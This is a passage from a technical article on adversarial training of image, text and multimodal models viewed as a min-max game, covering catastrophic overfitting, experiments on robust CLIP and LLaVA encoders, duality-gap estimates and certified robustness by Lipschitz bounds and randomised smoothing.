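so that the model errs when $m$ is positive. For $\theta\ge 0$ the margin slopes upwards at $\delta=0$, so the single step always goes to $\delta=1$.

| $\theta$ | Margin after the single step | Worst attack | Margin under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | $-0.6$ | 0.5 | $-0.1$ |
| 5 | $-4.6$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |

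Training uses only the single-step margin in the second column, which keeps falling as $\theta$ rises. The worst-case margin also falls at first, and at $\theta=1$ it is negative, so no allowed attack fools the model. Beyond that point it rises again, and at $\theta=5$ a weaker perturbation than the one used in training fools the model. The networks in *SORA*, described earlier, failed in this way, resisting large steps but not small ones.

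Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. In CIFAR-10 results that Cevher reports, an FGSM-trained network reached 42.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD at its best point, close to the 46.7% of a PGD-trained network. By the end of training, its accuracy under PGD had fallen to 1.5%, while its accuracy under FGSM was 94.2%, higher than its 75.4% on clean images.

Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern with a budget of 8/255. After training on FGSM examples, their wide network scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Accuracy can rise under attack because the attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network can learn to recover the label from it. They attribute the failure under PGD to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, which a network can memorise. With smaller budgets, where the loss is often nearly linear,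 they found FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

### What each step does achieve

Whatever attack $\delta$ the search returns, a small enough step against its weight gradient $g$ lowers the loss on that attack:

$$f(\theta-\eta g,\,\delta) \;\approx\; f(\theta,\delta) - \eta\|g\|^2.$$

This needs only a loss that is differentiable in the weights at that input. Mądry and colleagues rely on this point when the attack finds only a local maximum, arguing that progress against one true adversarial example is still progress towards a robust model. But $f(\theta,\delta)$ is only a lower bound on $\varphi(\theta)$, and lowering it does not necessarily lower $\varphi(\theta)$. Their plots have the same limitation. The loss on PGD examples falls steadily during training, which they read as evidence that training solves the min-max problem, but the plots show the loss only on attacks that PGD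 found. In the margin example, the corresponding curve falls all the way to $\theta=5$.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. It defends the method because, in practice, trained networks do resist the kind of perturbation they trained on. One can test this by attacking a network with a stronger search than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps, and it classified 50.0% of test images correctly under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Their MNIST network, trained with 40 steps, scored 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% under 100 steps from the best of 20 starting points. Both networks kept most of their robustness, unlike the FGSM-trained ones, but testing with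 the training attack overstated that robustness by about four points in each case.

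## What do experiments on multimodal models show?

Experiments on multimodal models have found stronger attacks and better networks, the two kinds of evidence that can refute a saddle point. The researchers were comparing defences, though, not looking for equilibria.

### Training a whole language model against image attacks

Malik and colleagues worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model is Vicuna. The first stage of its training fits the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model, using image-text pairs. The second stage tunes those layers and the language model to follow instructions about images. Malik and colleagues attacked the images in the second stage, using three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255, and froze the image encoder.

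They ran this training from both the ordinary CLIP encoder and a public encoder of the same size, whose developers had trained it against attacks from the outset on web images and captions. For comparison, they also put a FARE encoder into LLaVA without attacking the images in LLaVA's own training.

The tests used 500 images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. APGD, a refinement of PGD, ran for 100 steps against one reference caption or answer. A stronger "ensemble" attack used several references, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the examples that had withstood it. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures how much a caption's phrases overlap with those in human captions of the same image, and it can exceed 100.

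Average captioning score (CIDEr):

| Image encoder | Attacks in LLaVA training | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FARE | No | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Robust from the outset | No | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| Robust from the outset | Yes | 92.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 |

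Average question-answering accuracy (%):

| Image encoder | Attacks in LLaVA training | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 54.6 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| CLIP | Yes | 36.6 | 8.4 | 5.9 | under 1 |
| FARE | No | 48.5 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Robust from the outset | No | 51.9 | 43.0 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Robust from the outset | Yes | 49.4 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

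Adversarial training lowered both the clean scores and the scores under attack when it started from the ordinary encoder. It helped slightly when it started from the robust encoder. Under the ensemble attack, replacing FARE with the robust encoder added about 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 points of accuracy, and adversarial training then added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 points of accuracy. The extra training gave no gain under APGD at the training budget of 4/255.

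The accuracy gain is larger than the sampling error, which is about one point per model on 2,000 images. The captioning gain is harder to judge because CIDEr has no such simple error estimate.

Malik and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the encoder's adversarial training on images with text. They cite a robust classifier trained only on ImageNet, which did worse than FARE under the ensemble attack (7.3 CIDEr and 10.1% accuracy). But that classifier was also smaller and had seen far fewer images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from that of scale.

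### Different local solutions, or different problems?

The results may depend on the starting encoder because the two runs solved different problems. Malik and colleagues froze the encoder, so training could change only the layers after it, which depend on the encoder's output. If an attacker can give two images with different correct answers the same embedding, no later layer can answer correctly for both. The dependence also looks like what would happen in a game with several local solutions, where training settles in the nearest one, but that explanation is less simple.

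CLIP's encoder passes much of the attack's effect on to the rest of the model. The cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked images, measured after the connecting layers, was 0.53 with CLIP and about 0.95 in the adversarially trained model with the robust encoder. The lowest achievable worst-case loss may therefore be much higher with CLIP, however well training works.

Training from CLIP doesn't seem to have found the most robust model possible, even with that encoder. If the connecting layers had zero weights, the language model would receive the same input for every image, so no image attack could change its answer. Such a model could still get a good share of VQAv2 right by always answering "yes", because the dataset has many yes-or-no questions. The adversarially trained CLIP system scored 1.1% on VQAv2 under the ensemble attack, so training could have reached weights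 with a much lower worst-case error.

This doesn't prove that training got stuck in a poor local solution. The three-step attack used in training may have missed most of the damage, in which case the final weights could have a low training loss. The model was also trained on instructions and conversations, not VQAv2 questions. Either cause would produce a bad model regardless of the shape of the loss surface.

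A second comparison keeps the starting point fixed. When Malik and colleagues let training change the robust encoder as well, the captioning score under the ensemble attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, while clean scores rose slightly. Training could have left the encoder unchanged, so exact minimisation could not have given a higher worst-case training loss. Training may have failed to find the better weights, or a lower loss on three-step attacks at 4/255 may not carry over to ensemble attacks at 8/255. The encoder had learned its robustness from far more data than the instruction stage provides, so fine-tuning could easily have eroded it.

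Using more PGD steps in training did not help much. With one, three and five steps, the captioning scores under the ensemble attack were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7, and the question-answering accuracies were 27.3%, 30.2% and 29.8%. A test for different local solutions would have to start from both encoders with all weights trainable, and compare the final worst-case loss on the same training data under the same strong attack.

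### How much a stronger attack takes away

At 8/255, switching from APGD to the ensemble attack cut FARE's captioning score by two thirds, from 39.0 to 13.0. The robust encoder with adversarial training lost one third, from 65.3 to 43.5. APGD was much weaker than the worst-case attack on each of these models, so none of them formed a saddle point with it. Comparing the models under APGD alone would also have understated the differences between them.

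Targeted attacks gave similar results. Malik and colleagues tried to make the models produce three chosen captions for each of 25 images, using 10,000 APGD steps. Nearly every attempt succeeded against LLaVA with CLIP. With FARE, some attempts failed at 4/255 but few failed at 8/255, while most failed against both versions with the robust encoder.

An attack expected to be stronger is not always stronger in practice. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports tests of seven fine-tuned CLIP encoders inside LLaVA at a budget of 2/255. On COCO captions, FARE's score fell from 92.5 under APGD to 70.1 under an ensemble attack. On VQAv2, all seven systems were more accurate under the ensemble than under APGD, and FARE's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.7%. Accuracy measured under any one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy,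 and on VQAv2 the simpler attack, APGD, gave the lower limit.

Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to each image before passing it to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. This is a mixed strategy, because the defender in effect draws a slightly different model for each query. The attacker knew the range of the noise but not the draw, and attacked the loss averaged over several draws, which is the right objective against a mixed strategy. Scores under attack rose from near zero and became comparable to those of robust models, while scores on clean images barely changed.

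Malik and colleagues say that the defence does not hold up against fully adaptive white-box attackers. At least part of the large gain from randomising alone therefore came from the attack's failure to find the best reply to the noise, so the size of the gain is not reliable evidence of a large duality gap for the ordinary model.

### Modalities of unequal strength

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, asked how an attacker should divide a shared budget across modalities. They tested the HighMMT model on three tasks. CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) and UR-FUNNY (humour) combine video, text and audio, and AVMNIST combines images and audio. The attacks changed the features that the model computes from each modality, which made attacks on video, text and audio comparable.

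Let $x_m$ be the features of modality $m$ and $g_m$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The attacker may change $x_m$ by a vector of length at most $\lambda w_m\|x_m\|$, where the shares $w_m$ add up to 1. If the loss were linear, the best change would point along $g_m$, and the loss would rise by

$$\Delta L = \lambda\sum_m w_m\,\|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|.$$

Zhang and colleagues measure the vulnerability of modality $m$ by the product $\|g_m\|\|x_m\|$. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute this product for every modality. Their attack gives larger shares of the budget to modalities with larger products.

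The formula is linear in each modality's share of the attack budget, so following it literally would mean putting the whole budget on the most vulnerable modality. Zhang and colleagues instead spread the budget, using a temperature to control how evenly. Spreading makes sense when the loss is nonlinear, because the first part of the budget used on a modality may do more damage than the last.

The reallocated attack was usually stronger. On CMU-MOSEI with $\lambda=0.5$, a model trained with FGSM-PCO, a fast single-step method, had 61.7% accuracy under PGD with equal shares and 53.6% with reallocated shares. A perturbation at $\lambda=0.5$ can be large, since it is half as long as the features before the budget is divided.

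For defence, Zhang and colleagues did not train on the reallocated attack. Their method, VARMAT, trains on single-step attacks with equal shares and adds a penalty on the gradient lengths, $\beta\sum_m\|g_m\|$. The penalty falls most heavily on the modalities with the steepest loss. The comparison below gives accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under PGD at $\lambda=0.5$, for four single-step training methods:

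| Single-step method | Equal shares | Reallocated shares in training | VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.8% | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| FGSM-EP | 63.8% | 17.5% | 68.6% |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8% | 52.1% | 67.5% |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7% | 26.6% | 65.6% |

The largest improvements that Zhang and colleagues report, 12.73 points on CMU-MOSEI, 22.21 on UR-FUNNY and 11.19 on AVMNIST, are each the best case over four training methods and several attacks. On AVMNIST, the model with the 11.19-point gain was still only 12.7% accurate under that attack, and its clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%. Zhang and colleagues trained all the models at $\lambda=0.01$ and tested them against attacks 20 to 50 times larger. The experiments therefore measure how well robustness extends beyond the training budget, not how well training solved its own min-max problem.

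The middle column is the most relevant to that problem. Training on the more damaging attack gave worse models in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that recent fast methods reuse perturbations from earlier epochs, and that changing the budget between epochs disrupts this reuse. But FGSM-RS, which by their account uses no such information, also lost 20 points.

Ties between modalities could also contribute. If the attack concentrates on video until video is safe and then moves to audio, each step may undo part of the last one, as in the earlier example with conflicting image and text gradients. This is a guess, because nobody tracked the loss on each modality during these runs.

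In another ablation, the penalty uses the full vulnerability $\|g_m\|\|x_m\|$, which includes the size of the features. The trainer can exploit this by shrinking the features, which lowers both the penalty and the attacker's budget. Models trained this way scored 72.8% to 75.8% under attacks on the features. Under attacks on the inputs, where shrinking the features does not restrict the attacker, they scored 2.8% to 29.5%, compared with 9.6% to 53.7% for VARMAT.

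The attacker's allowed set in this feature-space game depends on the trainer's weights. The minimax theorem assumes that each player's set is fixed in advance, so it does not apply to this version of the game, regardless of convexity.

### Attacks on the text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues called their method for training CLIP's text encoder LEAF. They tested it together with a FARE image encoder. The image test was ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, and the text test was AG-News, which asks for the topic of a news item, with one character changed by a strong attack called Charmer. For the large CLIP model, accuracy was:

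| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each encoder protects its own modality but gives the other almost no protection. Combining them lowers robust accuracy on images by 1.6 points, so the two defences barely conflict when the attacker uses one modality at a time.

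The inner maximisation did not need to be very good. Training on randomly chosen character edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, more than half the 18.7-point gain from training on the best of 50 positions and 50 characters. LEAF's search took 3.2 seconds per batch, compared with 118 seconds for the full version of Charmer, and after one epoch of training the models differed by less than half a point. Robustness extended beyond the single edit used in training. CLIP and FARE models got almost nothing right at four or more edits, while the LEAF model was the most accurate at every number of edits up to five.

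LEAF also made search more reliable under attack. In a test with 1,000 text queries for COCO images, the attacker tried to pull each query towards an unrelated target text. Changing two characters in each query reduced how often the ordinary large CLIP model ranked the right image first from 49.1% to 30.7%. For the robust LEAF model, the rate fell from 48.7% to 40.2%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test an attacker who optimises both perturbations together. They acknowledge that such attacks could still succeed.

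The October 2026 study *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* tested eight defences that train only the image encoder against attacks on both images and text. One was the study's own method, TRAG. Like FARE, TRAG penalises movement of the image embedding away from the original, but its penalty is strongest in the directions in which small changes to a text move the original text encoder's output.

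All eight started from a medium-sized CLIP model and trained on image-text pairs with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The test was to find the right caption for each image in Flickr30k. Each score below averages the percentage of images with a correct caption ranked first and the percentage with one in the top ten. The clean and image-only columns average figures that the study reports separately.

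| Defence | Clean | Image attack (PGD) | Text attack (BERT-Attack) | Both, separately (Sep-Attack) | Both, coordinated (Co-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 81.1 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 26.1 | 51.7 |
| PMG-AFT | 85.8 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 58.1 |
| FARE | 87.8 | 68.7 | 53.2 | 33.5 | 55.4 |
| TRAG | 89.2 | 73.7 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 61.8 |

Word-level attacks on the text did more damage than attacks on the images, as one would expect of models whose text encoders had no adversarial training. The older retrieval tests described earlier, on models without defences, found the opposite. An attack on both modalities lowered the best defence's score from 89.2 to 35.4. The same defence looks more than twice as robust when tested only with image attacks.

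For these four defences, the drop under Sep-Attack was within about five points of the sum of the drops under the two single attacks. TRAG lost 15.5 points to the image attack, 35.0 to the text attack and 53.8 to Sep-Attack. The effects of the two perturbations therefore seem mostly to add up, although the image part of Sep-Attack may not be identical to the PGD attack in the second column.

Co-Attack coordinates its image and text perturbations, but it did less damage than the text attack alone on all eight defences. An exact joint attack with the same text budget would do at least as much damage as the text attack, because it could leave the image unchanged. Unless Co-Attack had a smaller text budget, its search therefore missed attacks that a simpler method found. The worst joint attack on these models may well be stronger than any in the table.

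### Two losses, two models

Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, trained the same CLIP encoder on ImageNet with both the TeCoA loss, which uses class labels, and the FARE loss, which uses no text. Each attack took ten PGD steps. They then tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on ImageNet and on 13 datasets that the training had not used. They also trained a combined model, CARE. The figures are accuracies for the large CLIP model, in per cent:

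| Loss | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| CARE | 2/255 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 40.3 | 63.6 | 48.1 | 30.3 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
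| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| CARE | 4/255 | 78.1 | 64.5 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 34.5 |

TeCoA beats FARE on ImageNet in every column. On the other datasets, FARE is clearly better on clean images. Under attack on those datasets, TeCoA leads when both models are trained at 2/255, and FARE leads when both are trained at 4/255, though only by half a point at the strongest attack. Nguyen and colleagues summarise this as TeCoA doing best on class names it has learned and FARE transferring better to new ones, which fits the clean results better than the attacked ones.

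The ranking also depends on the training recipe. In the October 2026 study, which used a smaller CLIP model and a perturbation budget of 2/255, FARE was slightly more accurate than TeCoA on ImageNet under attack (23.8% versus 23.3%). The study kept each method's own recipe, training TeCoA for ten epochs and FARE for two, so the loss is only one of several choices that determine the resulting model.

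CARE trains a TeCoA model and a FARE model side by side. After each step, it moves a third model's weights a little towards the average of the other two. The TeCoA and FARE models tend to drift apart, and earlier attempts to merge models with different training goals ran into instability. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give each model an extra loss that rewards agreement with the other on clean images. With this loss, a smaller CLIP model reached 25.4% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 23.7% when they instead overwrote both models with the merged weights every 1,000 steps.

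A loss that is not convex in the weights would produce this behaviour, because averaging two networks is then safe only while they stay close enough together. The paper's analysis of the extra loss, which treats it as a spring pulling the two models together, also holds only for small distances.

The side-by-side run is also evidence that ordinary TeCoA training does not find the best network. The TeCoA half of the pair reached 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255, compared with 44.3% for TeCoA trained alone with the same budget and architecture. These are test accuracies, so the extra loss may have improved generalisation instead of lowering the training loss. On the 13 other datasets, the same network did worse than TeCoA alone, at 28.4% against 31.9%. The joint run also took 83 hours instead of 48.

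### Oscillation and the duality gap

Most of these experiments evaluate finished models, so they give little evidence about whether training converged. Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation data, which is a sensible way to choose a model but would hide any oscillations during training. The clearest report of oscillations in a multimodal system is still the alternating dominance in UniGame.

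None of the studies in this section reports the duality gap of a trained multimodal model, and nobody appears to have measured it. To estimate it, researchers could first attack the finished model as strongly as possible to find its worst-case loss, which is an upper limit on the min-max value. They could then freeze the attacked examples and train a new network on them from scratch. The lowest loss that any network can reach on those examples is a lower limit on the max-min value, so the difference between the two losses would be an upper limit on the gap.

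A weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss, and imperfect training overestimates the lowest loss on the frozen examples. Both errors make the measured difference too small, so a small difference would not prove that the gap is small. A large difference would also be inconclusive, because the new network might learn to infer the correct label from the pattern of the frozen perturbations, as networks trained on single-step attacks do. Randomising the attack over several perturbations for each example would make that harder and bring the estimate closer to the mixed-strategy value.

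## What can be guaranteed about one trained model?

A provable statement about a finished model does not require an equilibrium. Fix the weights $\theta$. Any allowed attack plan $a$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss $\varphi(\theta)$. An upper bound needs a proof that covers every allowed attack at once, which researchers call a certificate. If the certificate gives the bound $U(\theta)$, then

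$$f(\theta,a)\;\le\;\varphi(\theta)\;\le\;U(\theta).$$

A weak attack or a loose proof widens this range, but the range stays correct.

### From one model to the whole game

Any trained model also bounds the min-max value from above, because that value is the lowest worst-case loss of any model. A bound from below comes from a distribution $\nu$ of attack plans that does not depend on the model. By weak duality,

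$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\,f(\theta',a)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\varphi(\theta')\;\le\;\varphi(\theta).$$

In the earlier game with two models, model B had a worst-case loss of 0.8. Against an attacker who tosses a fair coin between the image attack and the text attack, both models have an expected loss of 0.55. No model in that game can therefore have a worst-case loss below 0.55, and B is at most 0.25 above the best. (B is in fact the best single model, but this kind of bound can't prove it.)

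For neural networks, the minimum on the left is a non-convex problem, so training against the fixed attacks may overestimate it. Suppose the attacker always uses the image attack and training finds only model A, with a loss of 0.9. Treating 0.9 as a lower bound would wrongly rule out model B, which has a worst-case loss of 0.8. Poor training can therefore make this bound false, whereas a poor attack search only makes a bound looser.

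One solution is to minimise over all possible classifiers, which is a convex problem. The result can't exceed the minimum over networks, so it is a valid lower bound. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) turns this problem into a linear program. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the classifier gets example $i$ right under the worst attack. If the attacker can turn several examples with different labels into the same input, their $q_i$ add up to at most 1. The lowest possible error is one minus the largest average $q_i$ that satisfies these constraints. In the earlier example with "pin", "pot" and "pea", the best choice is $q_i = 1/2$ for each.

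*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the method to cross-entropy by maximising the average of $\ln q_i$ under the same constraints. With many classes there are too many constraints to list, so *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) keeps only those that involve small groups of examples. Dropping constraints can only lower the computed error, so the bound remains valid.

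Valid bounds of this kind can be weak. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can turn two images into the same image only if no pixel value differs by more than 16/255, and photographs of different things are rarely that close. If no two images with different labels are that close, the bound is zero. Dai and colleagues found a large gap between the optimal loss and the loss of adversarially trained networks. Some of the gap may come from poor training or limited networks, and some from the ability of an unrestricted classifier to memorise a finite dataset.

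### The gap of a pair

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed a gap that researchers can compute for a single pair of strategies. They had generative adversarial networks in mind, where one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. For a model and an attack plan, the gap is

$$G(\theta,a)=\max_{a'}f(\theta,a')-\min_{\theta'}f(\theta',a).$$

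It is never negative, is zero exactly at a saddle point, and is at least as large as the game's duality gap. For model B and the image attack, it is $0.8-0.3=0.5$, which equals that game's duality gap, so no pair in the game has a smaller value.

The gap also limits how far $\varphi(\theta)$ can be above the min-max value. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026), which uses such a game to estimate channel capacity, splits $G$ into the amounts each player could gain by changing alone. The pair's loss differs from the value of the game by at most the larger of these two amounts.

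Computing $G$ exactly is NP-hard. Grnarova and colleagues estimate it by copying each player and improving the copy with gradient steps while the opponent stays fixed. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* that neither copy moves at a stationary pair, so the estimate is zero even if a player could gain. With the earlier loss $-uv$, for example, a copy of the attacker that starts at $u=v=0$ stays there.

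Their remedy is to shift each copy slightly at random first. This works for $-uv$, but not when the better attack is far away. At the local saddle point $(1,-2.94)$ of the earlier game $0.2xy-\cos y$, the estimate would still be about zero, while the true gap is 1.26. A pair may therefore not be a saddle point even when the estimate is zero, though a positive estimate proves that it is not one.

*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) raises the opposite problem. Training may not lead to a Nash equilibrium, and the duality gap can then stay positive even when training has gone well.

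### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A simple certificate for one input starts from the margin $m(x)$, here the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the margin by at most $\tau r$. The number $\tau$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. No attack shorter than

$$R=\frac{m(x)}{\tau}$$

can then change the answer. With a margin of 3 and $\tau=4$, the certified radius is 0.75.

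The same two numbers give an upper bound on the loss. Within a distance $r$ the margin is at least $m(x)-\tau r$, so with $K$ classes the cross-entropy is at most $\ln\big(1+(K-1)e^{-(m(x)-\tau r)}\big)$. For two classes and $r=0.25$, this bound is about 0.13.

Finding $\tau$ is the hard part. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid value, but in a deep network it is often so large that the radius is useless. Estimating $\tau$ from a sample of inputs gives a smaller value, but doesn't prove that the value is valid.

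### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the Lipschitz constant of the network by changing the model. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p>1/2$, the certified radius in Euclidean length is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

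where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

An attacker who shifts the image by $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. Among all networks that give the leading answer with probability $p$ on the original cloud, the worst case is one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its probability of giving that answer falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above $1/2$ as long as $r<R$. The argument assumes nothing about the network's structure, so it covers non-convex networks of any size. However, it covers only the voting system, not the network on its own.

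With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 1.16. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this covers attacks that change every value by up to about 0.76/255. The usual budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all agree, the radius rises only to 1.6, because this shows with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is above 0.9993.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to models that write text. Differently worded answers would count as different votes, so a second language model first sorts the answers into categories, such as harmful and harmless. If this judge errs with the same probability $\epsilon<1/2$ in each direction and puts a share $q$ of the answers in the leading category, the true share is $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. This is at least $q$ whenever $q>1/2$, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that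 one can ignore the judge's errors.

That conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose 40% of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of those correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful answers harmless. The measured share of harmless answers is then $0.4+0.6\times0.3=58\%$, so the system wrongly certifies that most answers are harmless.

In tests on LLaVA 1.6 with $\sigma=0.5$, using 100 noisy images gave about half the average certified radius that 10,000 did. On four A100 GPUs, 100 images took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The text prompt stayed fixed. For one harmful prompt, the model complied on most of the noisy images, so there was no safe majority to certify.

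### A radius for two fused modalities

Many multimodal models compute scores for each modality separately and add them with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which is called late fusion. Let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be the margins of the two modalities, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ their Lipschitz constants. The fused margin is then $m=w_1\xi_1+w_2\xi_2$, and it changes by at most $s_i=w_i\tau_i$ per unit of change in modality $i$. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, prove that

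$$R\;\ge\;\frac{m}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}.$$

Perturbations of length $r_1$ and $r_2$ lower the fused margin by at most $s_1r_1+s_2r_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the denominator, $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, times the total length $\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2}$. The bound must hold against every wrong class, so the guaranteed radius is the smallest of the radii for those classes.

Suppose a model weights images and audio equally, with $w_1=w_2=0.5$. The image has a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, and the audio has a margin of 2 and a constant of 3. The fused margin is 2.5 and the denominator is $\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2}=2.5$, so $R=1$.

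| What the attacker changes | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Image only | $2.5/2=1.25$ |
| Audio only | $2.5/1.5\approx1.67$ |
| Both, total length | $1.00$ |

Certifying the two modalities separately would therefore be unsafe. An image perturbation of 0.8 and an audio perturbation of 0.6 are each well within the radius for that modality alone, but together they can lower the margin by $1.6+0.9=2.5$, to zero. Fusion still helps here, because an image-only model would have a radius of 0.75.

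Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, had proved a similar bound for models that join the two modalities' features before a linear classifier. They use it to explain why attacks on one modality often do much more damage than attacks on the other. Training tends to favor whichever modality is easier to learn from, giving it a large weight even if its Lipschitz constant is also large. On a dataset of video with sound, every training method they compared produced models that were more vulnerable to attacks on the audio than on the video.

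CLIP takes the dot product of its two embeddings instead of adding scores, but a similar argument works. For embeddings of length 1, the similarity changes by at most the sum of the distances the two embeddings move. A certificate is therefore still possible, even though the interaction between image and text perturbations makes the attacker's problem non-concave.

### Certificates that include text edits

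*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first certified defence for multimodal models. The system draws a small random subset of the elements in each modality, such as pixels or frames, makes a prediction from these subsets, and takes a vote over many draws. An attacker who changes a few elements affects only the draws that include at least one of them.

In MMCert's emotion-recognition test, each draw kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames in each modality, about 61% of draws contain none of them. The attacker can at most switch the other 39% of draws from the leading answer to the runner-up. This would narrow the lead by 78 percentage points, so any larger lead is safe. MMCert certified correct answers for over 40% of the test inputs against an attack of this size. An earlier method that draws from both modalities as one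 pool certified none.

At ten frames per modality, MMCert also certified none. Certification then requires the leading class to be ahead by about 93 percentage points, but the test used only 100 draws per input. Even if all 100 draws agree, they prove only that the leading class has a probability above about 0.91, so no model could have passed. The zero comes from a limit of the proof and doesn't mean that an attack exists.

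In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify robustness against a joint attack that perturbs an image within a Euclidean budget and appends tokens to the text. The system adds Gaussian noise to the image and gives each appended token a 0.25 probability of being replaced with a random one. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate smoothing certificates for the two modalities do not combine into a joint one. They then derive the exact worst case given the probability of the clean answer, and computing this worst case only requires solving an equation in one unknown.

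One test of a safety filter used 400 memes whose picture and text each look safe alone but are unsafe together. Subsampling in the style of MMCert certified none of them. The new method's average radius was 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone, and it certified 3.07 added tokens on average. These averages cover a subset of 100 memes for which at least one method gave a certificate. The new method certified 38% of memes at a radius of 0.5 with three added tokens, and almost none with five or more. If the attacker could change any token in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens.

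Much of the image radius comes from a low threshold. The filter flags an input as unsafe if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. The certified radius is then $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_0))$, where $p$ is the share of noisy copies that look unsafe and $p_0$ is the threshold. With $\sigma=1$, if half of an input's noisy copies look unsafe, its radius is 3.9, whereas under majority voting it would be zero. But the filter also blocks a harmless input if a tiny share of its noisy copies looks unsafe.

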